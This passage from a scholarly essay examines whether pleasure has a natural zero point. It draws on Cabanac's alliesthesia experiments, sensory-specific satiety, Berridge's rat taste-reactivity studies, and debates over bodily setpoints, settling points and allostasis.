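The original bath experiment also couldn't separate the effects of core and skin temperature. Someone sitting in cold water has a cold core and cold skin, so the hand ratings could reflect either. In 1972 Cabanac, Massonnet and Belaiche treated the two as separate variables. They let people choose a skin temperature and expressed the preferred temperature as a function of core temperature and average skin temperature.

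In his 1992 chapter, Cabanac writes that equations of this kind were practically the same as those for shivering and sweating. If so, the conscious search for a pleasant temperature and the body's automatic responses use much the same information, and warmth should turn from pleasant to unpleasant near the point where shivering gives way to sweating.

The match is looser than this suggests, because core temperature influences automatic responses more than five times as strongly as skin temperature does, while the two influence thermal comfort and behaviour about equally. This difference makes sense because skin temperature changes sooner than core temperature when the surroundings change, so a person who acts on it can move into the shade before the body has to lose water by sweating. But it also means the zero point of comfort can differ from that of automatic regulation. A person with cold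 skin and a core temperature of exactly 37 °C may want warmth even though their core temperature needs no correction.

### Pleasure as a sign of usefulness

In the 1979 review, Cabanac concluded from these experiments that pleasure is the sign of a useful stimulus and displeasure the sign of danger. He wrote that the central nervous system judges usefulness relative to the setpoint of the quantity concerned. Warmth is pleasant to a body below its setpoint because it is useful. This judgement need not involve thought, which Cabanac counts as an advantage because an animal can act in its own interest without understanding why.

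In the 1992 chapter, Cabanac uses the idea in a general description of sensation. Every sensation has a quality, such as sweet or cold, an intensity, a duration, and what he calls *affectivity*, which is positive for pleasure, negative for displeasure and zero for indifference. Affectivity signals whether to seek, avoid or ignore the stimulus. Like Young, Cabanac puts pleasure and displeasure on one continuous scale, with indifference between them.

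On this account, zero marks the stimuli that are not worth acting on because they would neither help nor harm the animal. This is a better reason for calling the zero non-arbitrary than the mere existence of a setpoint, since it ties the zero to a difference in what the animal ought to do.

Some pleasant stimuli, however, bring little or no immediate benefit. Saccharin is pleasant to a hungry rat but gives it no energy, and thirty seconds of warmth on one hand does almost nothing for a chilled body. Both can count as useful only if the nervous system responds to what such stimuli usually lead to, since sweetness usually comes with sugar and warm skin usually leads to a warmer core. This is a reasonable amendment, and it makes pleasure a prediction of benefit that can be wrong. The zero point of pleasure then lies where the *expected* benefit is zero, which may differ from the point where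 the actual benefit is zero.

### Pleasure that fades at normal temperature

Cabanac also claimed that pleasure is short-lived. According to the 1992 chapter, it is "actually observable only in transient states", while the stimulus is helping the body return to normal temperature. Once body temperature is normal, all stimuli lose most of their pleasure and tend towards indifference. A chilled person enjoys a hot bath intensely, then mildly, then hardly at all, and will eventually want to get out if it is hot enough.

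This is very close to Plato's account, in which pleasure accompanies restoration and ends with it. Cabanac says his results confirm an Epicurean principle, meaning that pleasure and displeasure are linked to the organism's well-being. But he agrees with Plato that the restored body feels indifference, whereas Epicurus thought this state was the greatest pleasure.

In the 2020 paper, Cabanac and colleagues propose that happiness should mean an indifferent hedonic experience, and that joy is the transient experience of pleasure. A happy person, in this sense, is at zero. Epicurus could accept much of this, but not the rating of zero. Agreeing on where the ratings cross zero therefore doesn't settle whether zero is a mediocre state or the best one to live in.

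During the hand test, the chilled subject's core temperature hardly changed, yet warm water was pleasant and cool water unpleasant. Valence depended on both the existing error and the direction in which the stimulus was expected to push it, which are the two factors in brackets in the illustrative formula. The experiments therefore don't quite support the change reading, on which valence follows movement towards or away from the setpoint. The pleasure fades because the error shrinks, although its transience might seem to favour that reading.

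The subjects were also rating only the water on the hand. A shivering person who gives it +2 may be miserable overall, so the ratings cannot show whether the person's overall state is pleasant or unpleasant. Chatonnet and Cabanac had found that core temperature was a good guide to general thermal discomfort in people sitting still in a water bath. The level reading may therefore be right about how the whole person feels, while the pleasure of a particular stimulus depends on what it would do to the body. If so, overall feeling and the pleasure of a stimulus have separate zero points.

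It is still uncertain how complete the fading is. Cabanac wrote that stimuli "tend to become indifferent", which allows for mild pleasures at normal body temperature, and later experiments found thermal pleasure in people whose core temperature had not changed.

### Cold against money and a video game

Even if pleasure signals what is useful for each bodily need separately, an animal that is both cold and hungry still has to decide what to do first. McFarland and Sibly argued in 1975 that because an animal can do only one thing at a time, its brain must be able to rank needs as different as warmth and food, which requires a common measure. Cabanac (1992) built on this argument in *Pleasure the common currency*. He proposed that the measure is pleasure, and that animals and people resolve conflicts between needs by choosing whatever brings the most pleasure in total.

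He and his colleagues tested this by putting bodily discomfort in conflict with another motive. Subjects could put up with cold for money or to play a video game. Other experiments set pain against money, or fatigue against cold. The subjects rated the pleasure or displeasure that each motive aroused, and the experimenters compared these ratings with what the subjects did. In *Pleasure in decision-making situations*, Cabanac, Guillaume and colleagues (2002) report that people settled these conflicts by maximising the sum of the two pleasures.

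Money and games were good choices because two bodily needs might interact through a shared reflex, but no reflex connects cold feet with a video game. If ratings of the two predict when someone will give up and leave, those ratings must be comparable in some way.

Predicting a choice by adding pleasures and displeasures requires a common unit, but not a real zero. If a person rates the game +2 and the cold −3, the total is −1, so the person leaves for a warm room with no game, where both ratings are 0. If 5 is added to every rating, staying is worth 7 + 2 = 9 and leaving is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so the person still leaves. The constant cancels out, as it does from the rewards of an agent in an unending task. But if the ratings of cold were on a scale with units half as large, the same cold would count as −6, and the sums would come out differently. These experiments therefore support a common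 unit for pleasure and displeasure but don't establish where zero lies.

Cabanac proposes to measure pleasure by ratings in people and by choice in animals. But if choice is the measure of pleasure, the claim that animals maximise pleasure is true by definition, the kind of circularity that Hull had avoided. Measuring pleasure by choice also ignores the difference between wanting and liking. Only the human experiments, in which ratings and choices are separate observations, can test the theory.

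The 2002 paper extended the tests to decisions with no obvious effect on the body. Subjects were told to use positive numbers for pleasure, negative numbers for displeasure and zero for indifference, and could choose the size of their own scale. In one experiment, 12 people read moral dilemmas from earlier studies, each ending with a proposed decision, and rated how pleasant or unpleasant they found the decision. The proportion who gave a decision a positive rating correlated strongly with the proportion of people in the earlier studies who had chosen it (a rank correlation of 0.85).

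A rank correlation measures only how similarly the two sets of proportions are ordered. If a positive rating marked the point at which people are willing to act, the proportions themselves should agree. In one version of a dilemma about a runaway train, 66% of the earlier subjects decided to act, but only 5 of Cabanac's 12 subjects (42%) rated the decision as pleasant. With so few subjects, the gap could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the zero of the ratings coincides with the point at which people become willing to act.

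In the next experiment, 12 other people rated the pleasantness of four possible responses to each of 50 everyday situations, such as finding a wallet in the street, and then chose one response for each. Every subject chose the highest-rated response more often than the quarter of the time expected by chance. A third group did the same with right and wrong answers to 50 short mathematical problems, with a similar result. When all four responses were unpleasant, the experimenters counted the least unpleasant as the highest-rated, so these tests too depend on the order of the ratings, not on whether they were positive or negative.

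The results also do not show that pleasure determined the choice. Someone who believes an answer is correct will choose it for that reason, and may enjoy reading it for the same reason. In the first experiment, Cabanac and colleagues say only that the correlation satisfies a necessary condition for their hypothesis.

### The definition of 2020

The meaning of alliesthesia widened as the experiments moved from baths to ethics. The 1979 review already included acquired tastes and aversions, and even the process by which a neutral stimulus becomes rewarding through association with a reward. In their 2020 paper, Cabanac and colleagues declare the sensory definition obsolete and say that alliesthesia now refers to "a modified outcome of the hedonic dimension of any mental process".

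The paper applies the term alliesthesia very broadly. People demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, and the paper counts this as alliesthesia because it takes it to show that the pleasure of money varies. It also counts learning to appreciate a work of art and coming to dislike meat because animals suffer. It describes a person under hypnosis who still feels pain but minds it much less as having positive alliesthesia. It includes grammar and politics because pleasure goes along with people's choice of sentences and policies. The paper also treats sensory-specific satiety as a perfect synonym for negative alliesthesia to food, which discards the distinction that made the orange experiment informative.

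The wider term would be useful if one mechanism adjusts pleasure to circumstances in all these areas, and the common-currency experiments give some reason to suspect that one does. But the new definition covers any change in pleasantness from any cause, so no observation of such a change could count against it. The older concept uses a person's core temperature and the temperature the body is defending to predict whether warm water will be pleasant, and that prediction could have failed when Cabanac tested it on people with a fever. A grammar test has no defended value, so no one could calculate the deviation from it in advance.

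Some of the examples do involve a different kind of reference level. Cabanac and colleagues cite evidence that satisfaction with an outcome depends on both its level and its distance from a reference level, and that people enjoy a game more when the result they want comes faster. These findings are relevant to the level and change readings. But the reference may be an expectation or whatever the person is used to, so this zero point can shift without any change in what the body needs.

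The same paper's description of exercise shows how the loss of precision makes a zero harder to identify. Sensations in the legs and chest that are indifferent at rest become increasingly unpleasant on a treadmill, and when the person stops, alliesthesia "became instantly positive". This could mean that the sensations became pleasant, which would be striking evidence for the change reading because the person is still hot and short of breath at that moment. But the definition also allows it to mean only that they became less unpleasant, in which case the ratings may never have crossed zero.

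## Whether fullness makes food unpleasant or only less pleasant, 1971–1991

In Cabanac's baths, the same water felt pleasant when the body was too cold and unpleasant when it was too warm. The results for food are harder to interpret. His subjects came to dislike sugar after swallowing enough of it, but fullness may only have taken away the pleasure, and something else, such as nausea, may have made the taste unpleasant. In that case, the body's need for energy would control only how pleasant food tastes, and a full stomach would mark the bottom of that scale, not the point where pleasure turns into displeasure.

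### Sugar after weight loss

Cabanac, Duclaux and Spector (1971), in *Sensory feedback in regulation of body weight*, tested whether a person's weight affects this loss of pleasure. At their usual weight, volunteers found sugar less pleasant after taking glucose. They then ate less of their normal diet until they had lost 8 to 10% of their weight, and repeated the test. This time glucose did not change their ratings. Once they had regained the weight, glucose made sugar less pleasant again.

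The glucose was the same each time, so it alone cannot explain the difference. Cabanac and his co-authors explained it by a setpoint for body weight, defended by a regulator they called the "ponderostat". In their account, sugar stayed pleasant after the glucose when the volunteers were below their setpoint because it was still useful to them.

This is a weaker inference than the one from fever, where shivering and cold skin showed that the defended temperature had risen. Nobody had measured the volunteers' weight setpoint, and researchers dispute whether people have one. The volunteers had also been eating too little for some time, and that alone might have kept sugar pleasant, however far they were from a defended weight.

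In an experiment Cabanac and Rabe reported in 1976, people lived for two weeks on a bland, nutritionally complete liquid, drinking as much as they liked, and lost about 3 kg. Glucose still reduced the pleasantness of sugar as much as it did in people who had not dieted. Cabanac proposed that the diet had lowered the setpoint, so these people were not below it. They also didn't report constant hunger, which fits that explanation. But 3 kg is about 4% of a 70-kilogram person's weight and roughly half the loss in the first experiment, so it may have been too little to have an effect.

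Other laboratories got mixed results. In *Relationship between obesity, weight loss, and taste responsiveness*, Rodin, Moskowitz and Bray (1976) found that obese and mildly overweight women liked increasingly sweet solutions more than women of normal weight did, and that dieting did not change this. After dieting, however, the women still found a milkshake pleasant even when they had already eaten or drunk something, which partly supports Cabanac.

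Kleifield and Lowe (1991), in *Weight loss and sweetness preferences*, separated recent weight loss from older weight loss in 40 women who all said they were dieting. After a 12-hour fast, the women rated five strengths of sugar solution before and after drinking glucose. Those who had lost a lot of weight in the previous three months found the sugar more pleasant after the glucose than those who had lost little, as Cabanac would predict. But women who were far below their highest past weight found the sugar less pleasant than the other women did, both before and after the glucose. If their setpoints had stayed near their highest weights, they should have liked sugar more. Kleifield and Lowe concluded that the results were inconsistent with setpoint theory. A defender of the theory could reply that a setpoint falls when someone keeps weight off for long enough.

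Some experiments did not find even the basic effect, that the calories in a sugary drink make sweet tastes less pleasant. In *Effects of sweetness perception and caloric value of a preload* (1983), fasting people of normal weight had a drink sweetened with sucrose, one sweetened with aspartame, or an unsweetened one. The sucrose dose was equivalent to 77 g for a 70 kg person, but the drink's calories did not affect how pleasant participants found the taste of sucrose.

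The most detailed record of ratings crossing zero comes from a later study that Cabanac co-authored, *Diet induced weight loss accelerates onset of negative alliesthesia in obese women* (2005). Ten women who had fasted overnight took a caramel or a small sip of a sweet vanilla drink every three minutes. Each time, they marked their pleasure or displeasure on a line with indifference in the middle. All began on the pleasant side. They reached indifference after 22 minutes on average, and their lowest ratings averaged 90 mm on the unpleasant side, slightly further from the middle than their highest pleasant ratings.

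So people's ratings of a sweet taste can clearly become negative. But the experimenters had told the women they could end the session when they felt displeasure, which may have led them to expect it.

After three months on a diet, the women had lost about 5% of their weight. The ponderostat theory predicted that sugar would stay pleasant for longer because they were now below their setpoints, but they became indifferent to it after only 16 minutes. The paper suggests that the diet had lowered their setpoints, perhaps because the food was less appetising. This makes the theory hard to test, because a lowered setpoint could explain any case in which sugar doesn't stay pleasant after weight loss. Also, no comparison group repeated the test without dieting, so the women may just have tired of the sweets sooner the second time.

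Seven women chose caramels and three chose the drink, but the ratings followed the same course with both. By the 22nd minute, eight caramels would have supplied roughly 200 kilocalories, and eight sips of the drink about 60. This suggests that repeated tasting may have mattered more than the energy consumed, though the evidence is weak because only three women took the drink.

### Tiring of one food

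Cabanac had found that glucose made sugar less pleasant but did not change the pleasantness of salt, and he attributed this to a change in the need for the nutrient. Barbara Rolls told Hetherington (2020), in *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety*, that she was curious whether the change depended instead on the taste of what people had eaten. The physiologist Le Magnen had already used the phrase *sensory-specific satiety* in 1967 to describe an experiment by P. T. Young, in which rats that had just eaten one food came to prefer others.

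Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981), in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, had 32 students taste eight foods, including chicken, chocolate, raisins and bread, and rate them on a scale like Cabanac's, from −2 to +2. Each student then ate one of the foods for lunch until satisfied. Two minutes after the meal, ratings had fallen by an average of 0.97 for the food eaten and 0.27 for the other foods. The figures were much the same after 20 minutes. The exception was roast beef, which the students who ate it liked as much afterwards as before.

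In a second experiment, 24 students ate sausages or cheese on crackers for lunch, followed by an unexpected second course. Liking for the food they had just eaten fell by 1.06, while average liking for seven other foods didn't change. Students who got a different food for the second course ate about twice as many calories in that course as those who got the same food again.

Digestion could not have made up much of an energy shortage within two minutes, and if it were responsible, the effect should have grown over the next 18 minutes. Later experiments also suggest that digestion was not responsible. According to Hetherington's interview with Rolls, sensory-specific satiety also occurs with foods that supply little or no energy. In *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content*, doubling the volume of a liquid food made it less pleasant afterwards, but doubling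 its energy content had no additional effect. When experimenters varied only the flavouring of cream cheese sandwiches between courses, people ate 15% more than when they had their favourite flavour throughout.

The drop in a food's pleasantness after a meal is poor evidence for an energy setpoint, because most of the drop is specific to the food eaten, whereas a person short of energy could use almost any food. A setpoint could explain the smaller fall of 0.27 in the ratings of uneaten foods, but the second experiment found no such fall, even though the students had eaten as much lunch as they wanted. Rolls and de Waal (1985), in *Long-term sensory-specific satiety*, found a lasting form of this food-specific drop in refugees in an Ethiopian camp, who probably had no energy to spare. People can apparently tire of a food while they still need it.

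Tiring of a taste doesn't explain all of Cabanac's evidence. Glucose makes sugar less pleasant even when it goes into the stomach through a tube, which bypasses the tongue. The effect also disappeared when his volunteers lost weight and came back when they regained it.

The evidence on swallowing seems to conflict. Cabanac's subjects went on liking sugar if they spat it out, but in a later experiment, people who chewed a food without swallowing it found its smell less pleasant afterwards. The amount of exposure may explain the difference, because the people in the later experiment chewed for about as long as food normally stays in the mouth during a meal, while Cabanac's subjects only took samples.

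These experiments also leave it unclear whether the food became unpleasant, because Rolls and colleagues reported average changes in the ratings. A fall of one point could take a food from "pleasant" to "neutral", or only from "very pleasant" to "pleasant". Edmund Rolls, one of the co-authors, wrote in *Smell, Taste, Texture, and Temperature Multimodal Representations in the Brain* (2004) that food eaten to satiety tastes "hedonically neutral". He also described monkeys that went from eagerly accepting glucose to rejecting it as they filled up, while the responses of certain neurons to its taste fell to zero. If those neurons track pleasure, as he believes, then an animal can refuse food that it no longer enjoys but doesn't find unpleasant.

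### Facial reactions to taste

People may also mix up pleasure with desire or hunger when they rate food. In studies of appetite, ratings of all three tend to rise and fall together. A sated person who rates a cake as less pleasant may only mean that they don't want any more of it.

Kent Berridge studied the problem using *taste reactivity*, a method that Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren had introduced in the 1970s. An experimenter sends a little fluid into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube and films the rat's face from below through a transparent floor. An observer who doesn't know what state the rat was in then watches the film in slow motion and counts positive and aversive reactions. Sugar typically produces positive reactions, in which the rat sticks out its tongue rhythmically or to the side, or licks its paws. Bitter quinine produces aversive reactions, such as gaping, shaking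 the head, rubbing the chin on the floor and flailing the forelimbs.

The rat does not have to choose or work for anything, so the method comes closer to measuring liking than a preference test. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make rats eat more without increasing their positive reactions, and damage to the dopamine system can make them eat less without reducing those reactions. The main doubt is whether the movements reflect felt pleasure at all. Grill and Norgren found that rats still make many of them after surgery has disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem, so some may be reflexes.

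*Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety* (Berridge, 1991) describes a first experiment in which 23 rats tasted weak sugar water, strong sugar water, distilled water and a bittersweet mixture of sugar and quinine. They tasted each in five states: after normal feeding, after 24 hours without food, after 48 hours without food, after an hour-long meal of baby cereal, and after receiving 10 ml of sweetened milk through a stomach tube.

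Both ways of filling the rats reduced their positive reactions to all three sweet tastes. Going without food for 48 hours increased positive reactions, most clearly to the bittersweet mixture, but 24 hours had no significant effect. Reactions to pure sugar didn't increase even after 48 hours, perhaps because they were already near their maximum. Rats are willing to eat after a day without food, so hunger seems to increase wanting before it increases liking.

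None of these states changed the number of aversive reactions. The bittersweet mixture is the most informative case because the rats already showed some aversion to it, which could have risen or fallen. It stayed the same, while positive reactions rose with hunger and fell with fullness. This also makes it unlikely that the full rats were just sleepy, since sleepiness should have reduced both kinds of reaction.

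A second experiment tested sensory-specific satiety in 11 rats. Berridge pumped milk or sugar solution into each rat's mouth until the rat repeatedly rejected it, by which time it had taken about 30 ml. He calculated that a 75-kilogram person would need to drink about 7 litres to match this. A minute later, he tested the rat with a small amount of one of the two fluids. Filling up on either fluid reduced positive reactions to both. Positive reactions to sugar fell further when the rat had filled up on sugar than when it had filled up on milk. The corresponding difference for milk was small and not statistically significant. Again, aversive reactions did not increase.

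Berridge concluded that satiety and aversion are different in kind, and that a full rat avoids food because the food has lost its appeal, without finding the taste nasty. However, a rat in his procedure could signal that it had had enough by spitting the fluid out with an aversive reaction, so while the pump was running some rats may have shown aversion that had gone by the time of the test. *Taste reactivity in satiated, ready to eat and starved rats* warns that reactions to taste change from minute to minute during access to food.

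Cabanac and Lafrance had used the same method in 1990 and reported a different result, that glucose in the stomach increased rats' aversive reactions to sweetness. Berridge gave two reasons for doubting that fullness itself was responsible. Cabanac and Lafrance had counted fluid dripping from a rat's mouth as an aversive reaction, but this happens even in anaesthetised animals. The glucose might also have made the rats feel ill, and illness can make a taste aversive. In Berridge's own experiment, strong aversion occurred in only two of the 92 trials with a stomach tube, and never after rats had eaten voluntarily.

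The objection about dripping is convincing because the two laboratories were partly counting different things, but the objection about illness needs more support. If any aversion after a large meal counts as a sign of illness, no result could show that fullness makes food unpleasant. An experimenter would need a separate sign of illness, such as the rat later avoiding a new flavour it tasted just before the glucose.

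The same doubt applies to Cabanac's human subjects. The person who came to dislike the smell of oranges had drunk a large dose of glucose on an empty stomach, which makes some people queasy. If queasiness caused the dislike, the rating may have crossed zero for a reason unrelated to any energy setpoint.

### Salt and water

Berridge, Flynn, Schulkin and Grill had found in 1984 that a lack of sodium could reverse rats' reactions to salt. Very salty water normally makes rats gape and shake their heads, but it produced mostly positive reactions after the experimenters depleted the rats' bodies of sodium. Unlike hunger, the lack of sodium both increased positive reactions and reduced negative ones. The change was specific to the taste of salt, and later recordings from rats' brains showed a matching change in the activity of neurons.

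Cabanac's idea that pleasure is a sign of usefulness may explain why salt can change from unpleasant to pleasant while sugar only becomes more or less pleasant. Very salty water harms an animal that already has enough sodium but can be valuable to one that lacks it. A rat can store extra sugar as fat, so sugar usually becomes unnecessary without becoming dangerous. Warmth is like salt, because more of it harms an overheated body.

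On this explanation, water should also become unpleasant in excess, since drinking far too much dilutes the blood dangerously. In a 2016 experiment, Pascal Saker and colleagues had people rate the effort of swallowing water when they were thirsty after exercise and again after they had drunk too much. People rated the effort about three times as high the second time. This shows active resistance to drinking, not just a loss of interest, but swallowing can take effort without being unpleasant.

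Even the salt experiment doesn't show that the reversal happens exactly at the sodium level the body defends. It compared depleted rats with normal ones, so it shows only that the reversal happens somewhere between their sodium levels. The reversal point must also depend on the strength of the solution, because rats with normal sodium levels like weakly salted water. At the same sodium level, a weak solution can therefore taste good and a stronger one bad.

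### One scale or two

Berridge took the 1991 results as evidence that pleasure and aversion have separate scales, since fullness had reduced pleasure without changing aversion. Another piece of evidence is that rats choose the weak sugar water and the bittersweet mixture about equally often, but react to them differently. Weak sugar water produces positive reactions and almost no aversive ones, while the mixture produces both, a difference that a preference test would miss.

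Two scales can still produce ratings that cross zero. Suppose that a person has separate amounts of pleasure and aversion but reports only the difference between them. The figures here are invented, but they follow the pattern of Berridge's results, with fullness reducing pleasure only:

| Taste and state | Pleasure | Aversion | Reported rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittersweet, hungry | 8 | 4 | +4 |
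| Bittersweet, full | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Pure sugar, hungry | 8 | 0 | +8 |
| Pure sugar, full | 3 | 0 | +3 |

The rating of the bittersweet taste goes from positive to negative even though the aversion to it never changes, while the rating of pure sugar can fall only to 0. The women in the 2005 study rated caramels strongly negative, so on this account they must also have felt some aversion. It could have come from a sickly quality that was there from the start but outweighed by pleasure, or from discomfort that built up as they ate. Their ratings don't show which, because a line with indifference in the middle records only the difference between pleasure and aversion.

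If pleasure has its own scale, zero means no pleasure and nothing lies below it. This zero is fixed, like that of the kelvin scale, so adding 5 to every value would wrongly assign some pleasure to a taste that gives none. A taste that gives no pleasure is not necessarily unpleasant, though. A food that produces neither pleasure nor aversion is neutral in a different way from one that produces a lot of both, even if a person would rate both 0 on a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant.

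When pleasure and aversion are both present, as in a good meal eaten with a headache, the sign of the total depends on how they are weighted. If a taste has a pleasure of 6 and an aversion of 4, the total is +2. If each unit of aversion counts double, the total is −2 and the taste is unpleasant overall. Researchers who subtract a rat's gapes from its tongue movements face the same problem. The counts don't show that one gape offsets one tongue movement, so the zero point depends on the weights the researchers choose.

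A brain might do this weighting itself. People's reports seem to fit a single scale better than rats' reactions do, as in Young's early experiments with mixed tastes. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, had argued in the nineteenth century that pleasantness and unpleasantness always appear in consciousness as opposites, one falling as the other rises. Berridge suggested that the brain might produce pleasure and aversion separately and merge them before a person is aware of either. The organism would then determine how much pleasure offsets a given amount of aversion, and the zero point where they balance would not depend on an experimenter's choice.

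He also offered the explanation that nobody had asked people the right questions. Cabanac and Rolls both used scales on which a taste could be pleasant or unpleasant but not both, so their subjects could not report a loss of pleasure without a gain in displeasure. In 2014, looking back on his early work with Grill, Berridge wrote that he thought the question of whether fullness makes food unpleasant or only less pleasant was still open.

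## Doubts about whether bodies have setpoints, from the 1970s to now

Cabanac explained his fever and weight-loss results by a setpoint that the body defends. Some physiologists doubt that the body has such setpoints. A body can keep a quantity steady without having a target for it, and if these physiologists are right, something other than a setpoint must determine whether valence is positive or negative.

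### A steady level without a target

Physiologists use the term *settling point* for a level that a system returns to without storing it as a target. Suppose a river brings 10 cubic metres of water a second into a lake, and the lake loses 5 cubic metres a second for every metre of water above its outlet. At 2 metres, the flows match. If a storm raises the level to 3 metres, the lake loses 15 cubic metres a second until it falls back to 2 metres. At 1 metre, it loses only 5 cubic metres a second, so it rises back to 2 metres.

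If the river's inflow doubles permanently, the lake, which has only a settling point, rises to 4 metres and stays there. In a reservoir with a setpoint of 2 metres, a keeper would open the gates until the water fell back to that level.

Body weight may behave like the lake. A heavier body burns more energy, so someone who starts eating more gains weight only until expenditure catches up with intake. If a body burned 30 kilocalories a day per kilogram (an invented figure), a person eating 2,100 kilocalories a day would settle at 70 kg and one eating 2,400 would settle at 80 kg. Someone who dieted and then went back to 2,400 would return to 80 kg, which could easily be mistaken for the defence of a setpoint.

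According to an essay in the series *Ingestive Classics*, David Wirtshafter and John Davis argued in 1977 that feedback could stabilise weight with or without a setpoint, and that the explanation without one was simpler. They thought that only finding a setpoint in the brain would justify believing in one. Forty years later, according to the essay, nobody had found one. Berridge also discussed settling points in a 2004 review of theories of motivation.

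Each model has trouble with some of the evidence, so simplicity doesn't decide between them. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, say that a setpoint fits much of the biology of energy balance but does not explain why so many people have become obese. A settling point easily accounts for the effects of cheap food and sedentary work, but has difficulty with some of the genetic and biological evidence. They also discuss a *dual intervention point* model, in which the body resists weight loss below a lower limit and weight gain above an upper one. Between the limits, weight drifts with circumstances. If valence followed the error in such a system, it would be zero at every weight between the limits.

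*Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, a 2018 review, found no consensus on which of these models is right and pointed out that all three come from animal data. Because it is unclear whether the body defends a particular weight at all, Cabanac's ponderostat is a poor basis for locating the zero point of pleasure in food.

### Temperature without a thermostat

Body temperature stays within narrow limits in very different climates, which looks like much better evidence for a setpoint. But Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* that the body is more like a water tank with two floats than a household thermostat. When extra water runs in, one float rises and opens an outlet valve until outflow matches inflow. When the tank leaks, the other float falls and opens an inlet valve. The floats, valves and lever lengths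 keep the water level within limits, although no part of the tank stores a target level.

Under a load, the water must settle at a different level from before, because the valve would close if the level went all the way back. Sweating works in the same way. Let T be body temperature, T₀ the temperature at which sweating starts, and α the heat that sweating removes for each degree above T₀:

heat removed = α × (T − T₀)

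Suppose, again with invented figures, that T₀ is 37 °C and α is 200 watts per degree. A person who has to lose an extra 100 watts warms up to 37.5 °C and stays there. People who get used to hot conditions sweat more for the same rise in temperature, so α might increase to 400, and the person would then settle at 37.25 °C. The body doesn't return to 37 °C in either case while the load lasts.

Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term "set-point" for T₀, the threshold at which a particular response begins. They list other definitions as faulty, including Cabanac's from 2006, "the value defended by a regulation", but accept his 1975 definition, which refers to a threshold.

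This gives two candidates for the zero of thermal pleasure, the threshold and the temperature at which the body settles. The threshold is more plausible, because someone who has settled at 37.5 °C is in heat balance but would presumably still enjoy a cool breeze. However, mammals always produce heat and have to lose it, so at least one of their heat-losing responses is always on. On this account the body is never exactly at a set-point, and if every departure from a threshold felt bad, nobody could ever feel neutral. Socrates' answer to the philosophers of flux, that people don't feel small changes, would help with this problem too.

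It is also unclear which temperature the thresholds refer to. In goats, sensors in the trunk and in the brain contribute about equally to the control of heat production and evaporative cooling. The brain temperature of freely moving pigs can vary by 1 °C without any visible response. Human Kinetics' *Thermoregulatory control remains controversial* describes a rival model in which the body regulates its heat content instead of its temperature.

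Romanovsky (2006), in *Thermoregulation*, rejects the idea of a single controller. He proposes that shivering, sweating, the widening of blood vessels and each kind of behaviour belong to separate loops, each with its own sensors, nerve pathways and threshold. The loops look coordinated because they all affect the same body. When one loop changes body temperature, it moves the temperature closer to the thresholds of some loops and further from those of others. Romanovsky calls the resulting temperature a *balance point*.

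Romanovsky's best evidence is that the thresholds can move separately. When bacterial toxins send a rat into shock, the brain temperature at which it starts producing extra heat falls by about 2 °C. The temperature at which it widens the blood vessels of its tail to lose heat falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. Critics reply that the rat needs narrow blood vessels to keep up its blood pressure, so another system has taken control of those in the tail. Romanovsky grants that this may be why they stay narrow, but the thresholds have still moved apart. A single setpoint cannot describe a rat that starts producing extra heat at one temperature and starts shedding heat at another, nearly two degrees higher.

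Pleasure presumably belongs with behaviour rather than with automatic responses, since its purpose seems to be to make an animal seek warmth or shade. Behaviour depends more on skin temperature than automatic responses do, and it relies partly on different areas of the brain. Romanovsky reports that rats still seek warmth and cold after damage to the preoptic area, which the automatic responses require.

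Cabanac's fever result survives most of these doubts. Fever raises the thresholds for both shivering and sweating, so one can say, without assuming a central thermostat, that warmth is pleasant when the body is colder than its current thresholds. This version replaces the single setpoint with several thresholds, which is harder to do when they don't shift together.

### Rewriting the lake as a goal-seeker

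Keramati and Gutkin, whose theory needs a setpoint to define reward, reply that the dispute makes no mathematical difference. An *energy function* can describe a system that settles. This quantity falls as the system moves and is lowest where the system comes to rest, and that lowest point serves as the setpoint.

In the lake, let h be the depth in metres. If we choose the unit of time to suit the lake's area, the depth changes at the rate 10 − 5h. Now define

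U = 2.5 × (h − 2)²

The slope of U is 5h − 10, which is the rate of change with its sign reversed. The lake's level therefore always moves downhill on U and stops at 2 metres, as it would if a controller were reducing its distance from a target.

The algebra is correct for the lake, but it doesn't show that the lake regulates its level. A cup of coffee also has an energy function, with its lowest point at room temperature, yet cooling isn't good for the coffee. When the river's flow doubles, the lake's function becomes 2.5 × (h − 4)², so the supposed setpoint moves to h = 4, whereas a real regulator would resist the disturbance. With several interacting quantities, there may be no function whose slope gives the motion.

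The rewriting also does not determine the size of reward. The distance |h − 2| and its fourth power both fall steadily as the lake approaches 2 metres, so either could replace U as a measure of how far the lake has to go. The three measures have only the location of their minimum in common, and the reward for a given change in level depends on which one is used. With the plain distance, the step from 4 to 3 metres gives a reward of 1, the same as the step from 3 to 2. With the fourth power, the step from 4 to 3 gives 15 times the reward of the step from 3 to 2.

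An experimenter can investigate whether an organism uses a target by giving it a new way to reach one. Rats in a cold chamber learn to press a lever that switches on a heat lamp. No reflex connects the lever with body temperature, so the rat's brain must register that warmth is worth having now and stop registering it when the rat is warm enough. A lake would not learn to open a second outlet. The rats' learning is evidence that something in the rat treats warmth as better or worse depending on the rat's state, as Keramati and Gutkin's theory requires. It is not evidence for a stored number, since a threshold in the rat's sensory nerves could have the same effect. Keramati and Gutkin allow that the setpoint in their equations may summarise many underlying processes.

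So the lack of a stored target is less damaging to the idea of a setpoint than it seems. The length of the lever fixes the level in the tank as firmly as a stored target would, and changing that level means changing the tank. The more serious problem is a level that the surroundings keep stable, as the river does for the lake.

### Setpoints that move

Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word *allostasis* in 1988 for regulation that works by prediction. Blood pressure, a standard example, falls during sleep and rises before and during effort. Sterling argued that the brain makes these changes to meet the demand it expects, so they are not failures to hold the pressure constant. As Keramati and Gutkin describe such models, an expected demand shifts the setpoint, so the present state becomes a deviation and the body prepares.

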